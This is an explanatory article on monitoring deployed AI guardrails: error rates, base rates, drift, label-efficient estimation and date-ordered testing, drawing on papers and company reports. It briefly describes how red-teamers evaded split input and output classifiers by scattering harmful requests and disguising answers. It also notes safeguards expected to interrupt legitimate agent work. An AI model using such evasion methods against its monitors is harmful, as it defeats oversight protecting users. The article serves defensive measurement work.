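# Monitoring AI guardrails after deployment: measuring decay, detecting attacks and testing changes

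## What guardrails do and why their performance changes after launch

A guardrail is a component of a deployed AI system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or planned actions, then allows, blocks or flags them. Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model give help that it should refuse. A guardrail is separate from the model's training, so it offers a second chance to stop them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, defines a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange pass and the model produces the harmful content.

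Guardrails also screen for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or other material to redirect the model that reads it. How much an injection or a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent (a model that acts through software tools) with permission to write to a database. So an error rate measured on chat traffic may not apply to agents, even if the attacks are worded the same way.

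### The main kinds, and one request on its way through them

The simplest guardrail is a written rule, such as blocking messages that contain a certain string or requiring a person's approval before an agent sends a payment. A rule takes little compute, is predictable and doesn't change until someone edits it. An input classifier is a model, usually smaller than the one it protects, trained on labelled examples to score how likely each request is to be harmful. An output classifier scores the answer in the same way, often while the main model is still writing it.

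A probe is a very small classifier that works on the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a full language model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

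Most large systems combine several of these. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks an assistant why nobody should mix two common cleaning products. The guardrails in this example are a written rule followed by the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The teacher's account passes the rule, and the main model begins to answer. A probe scores the model's activations as the text appears. The subject raises the score above a first, low threshold, as happens with about 5.5% of traffic in Anthropic's system. The system then passes the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of refusing. This classifier scores the question and answer together.

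The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Both scores are logits, which are on an open-ended scale where zero means even odds. If the probe returns 1 and the classifier −3 (invented values), the weighted sum is −0.8, or a probability of about 31%. With a blocking threshold of 50%, the teacher gets the answer. If the classifier had returned −1 instead, the sum would have been 0.1 and the probability about 52%, so the system would have refused the teacher's innocent question.

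An offline monitor is a slower, more accurate check run on stored traffic after the answer has gone out. It cannot recall an answer, but it can find patterns that no check on a single request would reveal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one in public beta. Its automated systems analyse conversations that business customers store in their own cloud accounts, look for series of requests that each seem harmless, and open a case for the customer's security team. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists similar layers of defence for its GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, safety classifiers and offline detection, on top of the activation classifiers that the company added for the previous model.

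### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

All of these guardrails except rules produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold at or above which the guardrail flags or blocks an item. That choice determines two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the guardrail flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it catches, so a miss rate of 5% means a detection rate of 95%. A guardrail's operating point is its false-positive rate and detection rate at the threshold in use.

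Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity, reports a fast detector that caught 88.9% of harmful requests at a threshold of 0.3, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. At 0.2, the same detector caught 95.5%, but its false-positive rate rose to 16.2%. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, was 0.966 in both cases because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but operators cannot use it to predict how many customers will be wrongly refused, because that number depends on the threshold.

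Developers set thresholds in different ways. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates on a validation set, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same threshold, one of these classifiers refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. A guardrail's performance at a given threshold therefore depends on its traffic, and this dependence causes most of the problems after launch.

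Published refusal rates also need care because they count harmful and benign queries together. Anthropic ran its final system in shadow mode for a month from December 1, 2025, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of all queries. If attacks are rare, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, but the miss rate cannot be estimated from this figure.

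### Why most flags are false

The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is probably very small in a general-purpose service.

Take a service with 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail with a 95% detection rate flags 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests, or 9,999. The day's total is 10,094 flags, and 95 of them are real: 0.9%. This share, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is the guardrail's precision. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

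precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| False-positive rate | Real flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Catching more attacks hardly improves precision. A guardrail that caught all 100 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 1%. Nearly all of the gain comes from lowering the false-positive rate, and even at one false alarm per ten thousand benign requests, only about half of flags would be attacks. This is also a reason to use the two-stage design, because a false alarm at the first stage only adds a little computation, and only the second stage can withhold an answer from the user.

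Test sets hide this problem because they contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. The set used for the *CT0* figures has 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones. A cascade that sends uncertain cases to a larger model detected 94.4% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the benign ones, for a precision of 98.4%. At the same rates, in the service above with 100 attacks per million requests, precision would fall to about 0.06% and the cascade would flag about 148,000 benign requests a day.

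Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real attacks, can also change while the guardrail's error rates stay the same. If attacks double to 200 a day, precision at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 0.9% to 1.9%. A security team that tracks only precision would see an apparent improvement on the day an attack campaign began.

### Four causes of change

Drift is a change over time in traffic, attacks or the model that alters a guardrail's error rates. It has several causes, which require different repairs.

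Benign use changes after launch, as when people begin to paste in whole documents or a new customer brings a kind of work the developers did not anticipate. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalised badly to long ones, and that one common design raised too many false alarms on long texts. They had deliberately left long inputs out of the training data because including them made training more than ten times as expensive. The use of agents brings a similar shift. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. This kind of drift can occur without an attacker, and it mainly affects the false-positive rate.

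The miss rate rises as attackers adapt. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for requests and answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people whom the company had asked to attack the system exploited this separation. They scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, or had the model word its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the question. These attacks also made the protected model less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack, but only to 49% under another. A spread that wide suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy even less. Anthropic responded with the classifier that scores question and answer together. In testing, attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt as in the earlier system.

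A guardrail's performance can also change when the operator replaces the model it protects. A probe depends on one particular model's activations, so a new model generally needs a new probe. A text classifier will still run, but on different text. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If everything the model does not refuse goes to an output classifier, the harmful answers reaching that classifier fall from 41 per hundred attempts to between 8 and 9. The classifier's precision would then drop even if both of its error rates stayed the same. The error rates may well change too, since the attacks that still work on the stronger model are unlikely to be a random sample of the old ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods before the launch. This is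 a sensible check on known attacks, but it cannot reveal a change in the false-positive rate, which has to be measured on benign traffic.

Finally, a guardrail's measured performance changes when people revise the policy that defines which requests are harmful. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so the same request can be acceptable from one customer and forbidden from another. It also expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and plans to keep recalibrating them. Each time the policy changes, some decisions that were correct become errors, even though neither the traffic nor the guardrail has changed. Old labelled examples also become outdated, and a team that keeps testing against them is measuring compliance with the old policy.

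### NIST's argument that no fixed set of guardrails is enough

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. His paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced the result on June 9. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed system of rules for checking proofs leaves some true statements unproven.

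The argument begins with the set of all prompts that a policy forbids, which is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting harmless words in front of it. For any large number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length *n* or less and each outputs at most one prompt. If a checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts, a short program could search through all prompts and all proofs in order and print the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n*. But the program outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. The checker can therefore never verify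 the statement for any of these prompts, although it is true of them all. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That last step is less rigorous than the theorem. The statement that escapes the checker is about the length of programs, not whether *x* is harmful, and a guardrail can block *x* without settling anything about program lengths. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt consists of a single rule and is subject to the theorem like any other, yet no harmful prompt gets past it. That guardrail is useless because it also blocks every ordinary prompt. A defender wants to know whether a guardrail can stop all harmful prompts while letting ordinary ones through, but false positives play no part in the proof.

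The practical conclusion may well still be right, but the record of attacks supports it better. Even after Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers as a two-stage system, expert testers with automated tools found jailbreaks that worked across a range of forbidden questions, though it took them substantial effort. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

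The proof also doesn't show how many evading prompts exist, how much effort it takes to find one, or how fast a given guardrail decays. The theorem is consistent with a guardrail that keeps its detection rate for years and with one that loses half of it in a month. Only measurement can distinguish the two, for instance by running an unchanged detector on progressively later traffic. Vassilev notes that the proof contains no method for finding such prompts, and he sees this as an opportunity for defenders. NIST advises keeping red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) searching for new jailbreaks, updating the guardrails with what they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make the next exploit require more resources than attackers have.

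For the operator, this advice becomes a repeating cycle of work. The operator first measures the current error rates, because an alarm needs a normal level to compare against. When the rates change, the alarm should come soon enough to act on. Someone then has to find the attack in the traffic, or establish that there is none and that the cause is a new model or a new kind of customer. The operator can decide whether to change the classifier, the threshold or a rule only after finding the cause. The changed guardrail needs a test before release, which is difficult because nobody knows what would have happened if the old one had allowed the requests it blocked. Incident response, from suspending accounts to notifying the authorities where the law requires it, comes last in this order, although its deadlines may start when the alarm goes off.

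## Estimating current error rates from a small number of labels

A guardrail's logs record how many requests it blocked, but not how many of its decisions were wrong. To estimate that number, someone has to label a sample of the traffic as harmful or benign, count the guardrail's errors in the sample, and extrapolate to the rest. Labels are expensive and harmful requests are rare, so the operator has to choose carefully which requests to label.

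### What to log

For each request, the log should record the guardrail's score, the threshold in force, the decision, the category of harm, and the versions of the guardrail, the main model and the policy. Without the versions, nobody can tell later whether an error rate rose because attackers adapted or because the operator changed the model. The log should also record the probability that the request would be sampled for labelling. If reviewers read one in ten suspicious requests and one in five hundred of the rest, they need those probabilities to turn their counts into rates. The log should include these probabilities for blocked requests too, if the operator later wants to estimate what a different guardrail would have done with them.

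*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy, which is statistically much the same problem as counting a guardrail's misses. Each run stores the sampled items with their weights and labels, along with the versions of the policy, labelling prompt and labelling model. Staff can then trace an odd number by querying these records instead of starting a new study.

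Privacy rules limit how much of this an operator can keep. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*, the company removes deleted conversations from its back-end storage within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a conversation, including one on a consumer account, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Where users delete their chats, flagged traffic can therefore be kept years longer than allowed traffic, which contains all of the guardrail's misses. An operator with such rules may no longer have last year's misses to check, though it can still recheck the false alarms.

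Some business customers have had agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so there is nothing to sample. Anthropic changed this for some of its models from June 9, 2026, in a notice that circulated as *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. If data is kept for only 30 days, reviewers have to label the sample within that time, and they cannot relabel it if the content policy changes the following year. The scores, versions and sampling probabilities contain no user text, so an operator may be able to keep them for longer.

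### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

Suppose a guardrail receives 1,000,000 requests a day and flags 10,000 of them. All of its false alarms are among those 10,000, so reviewers label a random 500 of them and find that 475 (95%) are benign. That implies about 9,500 false alarms a day, give or take 190. To get the false-positive rate, they divide by the number of benign requests, which is close to a million however many attacks the guardrail missed. The rate is about 0.95%, and 500 labels are enough to give a 95% confidence interval of 0.93% to 0.97%.

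The other 500 or so flags are attacks that the guardrail caught. The attacks it missed are unmarked among the 990,000 requests it allowed. If it missed 200, a random sample of 2,500 allowed requests would contain 0.5 harmful requests on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none.

### Stratified sampling and the rule of three

The operator can improve on this with stratified sampling, by first running an offline monitor over the allowed traffic and then sampling the requests it marks as suspicious more heavily. Suppose the monitor marks 5,000 of the 990,000 allowed requests as suspicious. Reviewers label 500 of these and find 20 harmful. They label 2,000 of the other 985,000 and find none.

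For each group *h*, let *N* be its size, *n* the number of requests that reviewers labelled and *k* the number they found harmful. The estimated number of misses is:

*M* = Σₕ *N*ₕ*k*ₕ / *n*ₕ

The suspicious group contributes an estimated 5,000 × 20/500 = 200 harmful requests, and the other group contributes 985,000 × 0/2,000 = 0. Each harmful request in the suspicious sample represents 10 in its group, and each one in the other sample would have represented about 492.

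The usual variance formula understates the uncertainty in the total of 200. It adds up *N*²*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* over the groups, where *q* is the harmful share in each sample. This gives a standard error of about 44 and a 95% interval of roughly 115 to 285. All of that error comes from the suspicious group. The other group adds nothing because its 2,000 sampled requests were all clean, but that doesn't prove that all 985,000 requests in the group were clean.

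A better upper bound is the largest harmful share that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing harmful in the sample. If the share is *q*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* random requests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 requests the upper bound is 0.15%, and 0.15% of 985,000 is about 1,480 harmful requests. With 500 attacks caught and 200 missed elsewhere, the miss rate could be 29% if those 985,000 requests contain no attacks (200 out of 700), or about 77% if they contain 1,480 (1,680 out of 2,180).

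Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the traffic that looked harmless. Even if reviewers labelled all 5,000 suspicious requests, the bound of 1,480 would not change. To bring it down to 200, they would have to label about 14,800 of the other requests and find nothing harmful. An operator who spends the labelling budget on suspicious requests will find more harmful ones, but will learn only about attacks that the monitor already detects.

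Pinterest replaces the two groups with a continuous scale. Its system samples each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a classifier's risk score, then divides the item's contribution to the estimate by that probability. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that, at the same budget, this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. In their simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. However, sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few items with tiny sampling probabilities dominated the estimate. An outdated risk score widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate essentially unbiased, because the score affects only which items are sampled, not how they are labeled.

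### Correcting for an AI judge's mistakes

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items per day in each of three policy areas. It can afford this because it uses an AI judge, a language model that reads the policy and labels each item, which costs about 95% less than human review. But the judge makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, these mistakes mostly push the estimate upwards.

Let *b* again be the true share of harmful items, and let *d* and *f* now be the judge's own detection rate and false-positive rate. The share that the judge marks as harmful is:

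*p* = *db* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Dobi and colleagues consider a true share of 0.1% and a judge with *d* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, which sounds excellent. Among 1,000,000 items, 1,000 are harmful. The judge finds 900 of them and wrongly marks 999 of the others, for a total of 1,899. The measured share is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Solving the equation for *b* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

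*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the correct share. But the operator has to estimate *f*, which is hard to do precisely. If people check 2,000 benign items and find two that the judge wrongly marked as harmful, the estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.36%. At the upper end, *f* exceeds *p* and the corrected share of harmful items is negative. People would have to check about 100,000 benign items to reduce the standard error of *f* to 0.01 percentage points. Pinterest therefore sizes its validation sets by the number of benign items. It applies the correction only when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured share or the judge's bias approaches the smallest change in the metric that must be detectable.

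When the judge is weak, *d* is only slightly larger than *f*, so the denominator is small and small errors in the numerator become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the difference between *d* and *f* can also depend on which model's answers the judge is reading. For one judge, Mistral Large, the difference was 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, reusing a judge's error rates from one model for another made the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. An operator who replaces the main model should therefore check the judge again on the new model's answers.

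When a judge flags nothing (*p* = 0), the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's detection rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's food-ordering agent, whose automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the notes had no effect because the developers had built the gate to fail a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. These were defects in service, such as orders placed without a clear confirmation, but a safety team could also build a gate that ignores its judge's notes. A reported rate of zero is therefore a reason to send a few known attacks through the whole pipeline.

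### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating *d* and *f* separately. It uses the judge's labels on a large sample, then corrects them by the judge's average error on a small sample that people have also labelled. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the version with a tuning parameter *λ*, which sets how much weight the judge's labels receive:

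estimate = human average + *λ* × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small sample)

Suppose people have labelled 500 of the 5,000 suspicious requests and found 4% of those harmful. The judge marks 6% of the same 500 as harmful, and 7% of the other 4,500. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4% + (7% − 6%) = 5%, or 250 harmful requests. With *λ* = 0.5, it is 4.5%, or 225.

The gain in precision depends on how well the judge agrees with people. If the judge caught 18 of the 20 harmful requests in the small sample and wrongly marked 12 others, the standard error with *λ* = 1 is about 42 requests, hardly better than the 44 from human labels alone. With *λ* = 0.5 it falls to about 32, and matching that with human labels alone would take about 930 labels instead of 500. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the judge is biased. With a suitable *λ*, which is near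 zero for a useless judge, it is also at least as precise as the estimate from human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels such a study needs.

Relying on machine labels without a human sample is risky. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, confidence intervals built from uncorrected machine labels did not contain the true value.

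Prediction-powered inference requires the small human-labelled sample to resemble the large one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate becomes biased if the two contain different shares of positives, as happens when a team fills its labelled set with known attacks. The Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid in that case, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. An operator who deliberately labels more of the suspicious items can keep prediction-powered inference valid by weighting each label according to its sampling probability, an approach that *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops.

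Neither method solves the problem of the 985,000 requests that looked harmless, where the 2,000 clean labels are still consistent with up to 1,480 attacks. The Rogan-Gladen correction can give a smaller number, but only by using a detection rate for the judge that comes from other data. Suppose the judge reads all 985,000 requests, and people check everything it marks and confirm 90 attacks. If the judge detects 90% of attacks, there were 100 in total, but if it detects only 10% of the kind that slips past the guardrail, there were 900. The operator usually knows the detection rate only for attacks that someone has already found, so the smaller number depends on the undiscovered attacks being similar.

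A judge is also less useful for reducing the number of human labels needed when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge that reads unlimited traffic with using them to estimate the rate directly. The judge has the greatest advantage when about half of the items are positive. By their formula, if 0.1% of items are harmful and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and benign ones, it has to be right about 99.9% of the time to beat direct human labelling. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to do so, even at the more favourable rates there. This comparison is for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference with a good *λ* cannot do worse than the human labels alone, but it may not do much better when harm is rare.

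### What each source of labels misses

| Source | Most useful for | What it systematically misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of a random sample | Both error rates, given enough labels | Rare attacks, and harm that only a specialist would recognise |
| Offline monitor | Finding misses in allowed traffic | Attacks that fool it as well as the guardrail, and traffic that the operator may not store |
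| User appeals | False alarms | Nearly all misses, and false alarms that users do not report |
| Red-team tests | Detection of specified attacks | Attacks nobody has tried, and the frequency of attacks in real traffic |

The estimates above assume that human labels are correct, but people are poor at spotting rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images were positive, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote among seven students did slightly worse, because voting amplifies an error that most voters share. If reviewers missed half of the harmful requests, the 2,000 clean labels in the example would be consistent with up to about 3,000 undetected attacks rather than 1,480.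 Reviewers trained in the policy may do better than students, but attacks are also much rarer than one in ten, which may raise the miss rate.

A guardrail team could partly remedy missed attacks with little effort by mixing known attacks into its review queue and telling reviewers whether they got those right, as long as it leaves the known attacks out of the estimate. Epping and colleagues did this with medical images on a platform where people label them for prizes. Of the images they wanted labelled, 20% were positive. When they increased the share of positives among the images with known answers from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer positives but raised more false alarms.

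Appeals and user reports are a biased sample of errors because they come from people with a reason to complain. Someone whose jailbreak worked will not report it. Pinterest found that its measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some users do not report content they went looking for. Appeals do help identify false alarms, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists user feedback as one way the company refines its classifiers. But appeals may fall because frustrated customers have left, even if false alarms are just as frequent.

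Red-team results depend heavily on whether success means getting a single forbidden answer or finding a jailbreak that works throughout a subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the company's classifiers on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four did so on all eight. The company cautions that these tests used earlier and larger classifiers than the ones it deployed, and that attackers will adapt. In an automated test of the newer classifiers, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts. That rate covers known methods, so a team that used it in the Rogan-Gladen formula as the detection rate for all attacks would probably underestimate how many attacks it misses.

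Red-team attacks are still valuable for checking the other sources, because the team knows the right answer. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitors on traffic from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, to see how many of the successful jailbreaks the monitors would identify. An operator can also put the same attacks through human review without telling the reviewers, to measure how many they detect. All the other estimates rely on these reviewers' labels.

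## Testing a guardrail on traffic in date order

Labels from a single week give a guardrail's current error rates. An operator who keeps dated labels from many weeks can also measure how fast those rates change by training a guardrail on the older traffic and testing it on the newer. Many published tests instead divide the examples into training and test sets at random, which hides decay.

### Why a random split hides decay

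Jailbreaks spread when someone publishes a template, a text with a blank for the forbidden request, and other people paste their own requests into it. Suppose a template first appears in December and users send 200 copies by the end of the year. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the year's traffic to the training set and the rest to the test set, about 160 copies will be in the training set and about 40 in the test set. The guardrail will probably catch those 40 because its training set contains the same text about 160 times with other requests in it, whereas the training set of a guardrail trained in June would contain no copies.

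Malware researchers met this problem earlier because malicious programs also come in families of near-copies. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Ten-fold cross-validation shuffles the data, splits it into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Under this method, one classifier had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate) of 0.91 and another had 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the same two classifiers scored 0.58 and 0.32, respectively.

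A random split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compares several models for detecting attacks on power grids. The model that made most use of the sequence of events had the best score on shuffled data, 0.99, but scored only 0.87 in date order. A decision-tree model fell less, from 0.95 to 0.89, and overtook it. Tasks can leak between training and test sets, just as attack wording can. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), a random split of agent traffic raised AUROC by 25.8 points because the two sets shared tasks.

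### The date-ordered procedure

The developer picks a day *t*, then trains the guardrail and sets its threshold using only examples from before *t*. Without changing either, the developer measures the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately in each later window, such as each month. Repeating this with several values of *t* makes the result depend less on any one cut-off date. In the power-grid tests, the average score across eight cut-off dates was 0.88, while a single split at the three-quarter mark gave 0.80 and would have exaggerated the decay.

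Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for such a test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test window, harmful and benign examples must come from the same period. If all the attacks date from 2023 and all the benign requests from 2026, a classifier can do well by recognising the year, for instance from the products that people mention.
- The share of harmful examples in the test must be close to the real one, since precision, and therefore F1, depends on it.

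They also proposed a summary measure, the area under time. If *f*ₖ is the score in window *k* and there are *N* windows:

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁) / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

This is roughly the average score over the period. Over 24 months, it was 0.64 for a neural network and 0.58 for a simpler linear classifier. But the linear classifier did better in the first few months, so a team that retrains every quarter might prefer it. Such a team therefore needs the monthly scores as well as the average.

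Testing in date order requires dated examples, which most security benchmarks lack. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, notes that a dataset from a single point in time cannot show drift, however one splits it.

### JailbreaksOverTime: ten months of dated jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set of dated queries for jailbreak detectors. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023.

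About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on whether they worked. The researchers recovered the votes for 76 suitable templates from 188 Internet Archive snapshots of the site's data. Votes don't show how often people used a template, so the researchers simulated its use. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, and each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. Novices picked templates with probability proportional to net votes, while experienced users followed trends, picking with probability proportional to how fast the votes were rising.

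Suppose template A has 300 net votes and gains 2 a day, while template B has 100 and gains 8 (invented numbers). Novices would choose A 75% of the time and experienced users 20%, so A would make up about 47.5% of the day's draws. Each template enters the data on the day it gained the most votes, which the researchers treat as the day it became widely known, though some people had presumably used it earlier.

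About 900 more jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites. Its labels were too inaccurate to use directly, so the researchers started with 3,219 prompts, removed duplicates and stories written to obtain one particular answer, and checked the rest largely by hand. They filled the blank in each template with a different harmful request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

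The benign queries come from WildChat. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, the researchers ran every query through a language model and read the 1,200 whose answers were flagged as toxic. They found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed against that model would have stayed in the benign set.

### How fast the unchanged detector decayed

The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, as the detector on the first month of data and did not update it afterwards. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its miss rate in the last month was only 2.5%, so the decay looked worse under the stricter limit on false positives.

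These percentages represent few missed prompts. The data has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is about 21 misses and 0.2% is less than one. Many of each month's prompts are copies of the same popular templates, so one or two unfamiliar templates could account for most of the 21 misses. The 0.1% limit on false positives allows only about 20 of the 19,650 benign queries to score above the threshold, so a handful of odd queries could move the threshold. An operator also can't hold the false-positive rate at exactly 0.1%, because they have to set the threshold using past traffic.

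The real decay may have been larger. Llama 3.2 came out in 2024, and its training data may include jailbreaks published in 2023. If so, the detector was exposed to some later attacks before the study began, which breaks the rule that all training data must be older than the test data.

Another reason for caution is that all of the benign queries come from WildChat and nearly all of the jailbreaks come from elsewhere, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise a text's source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect on 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, but 0.912 when tested on a collection left out of training. A detector that relies on such cues will look accurate in every month, even if it is getting worse at recognising attacks.

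### Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels

The researchers' first remedy was self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels it assigned itself. People label the first month of data. Each week after that, the current detector labels the new prompts without human review, and the researchers train the next week's detector on all the data collected so far. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the average miss rate over the nine months from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining each week on correct labels for every prompt.

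A detector can improve by training on its own labels, probably because most new attack templates resemble older ones. The detector still recognises them, though with somewhat less confidence, and retraining on the new wording helps it detect the next variation. But if a template is so unusual that the detector labels it benign, every copy enters the training data with the wrong label, and the next detector is more likely to miss it.

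The other experiments show how easily self-training can stop working. The table gives miss rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
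| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining of only the final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining of a model a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

Self-training did worse than leaving the detector alone in three of the five set-ups. It also did slightly worse, missing 2.2%, when the researchers tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about. The smaller differences may be noise, because the researchers repeated only the main experiment, where the unchanged detector's 2.0% miss rate had a margin of two percentage points either way. The gap between using the detector's own labels and using correct ones is less likely to be noise, since correct labels brought the miss rate to 0.3% or less in every row.

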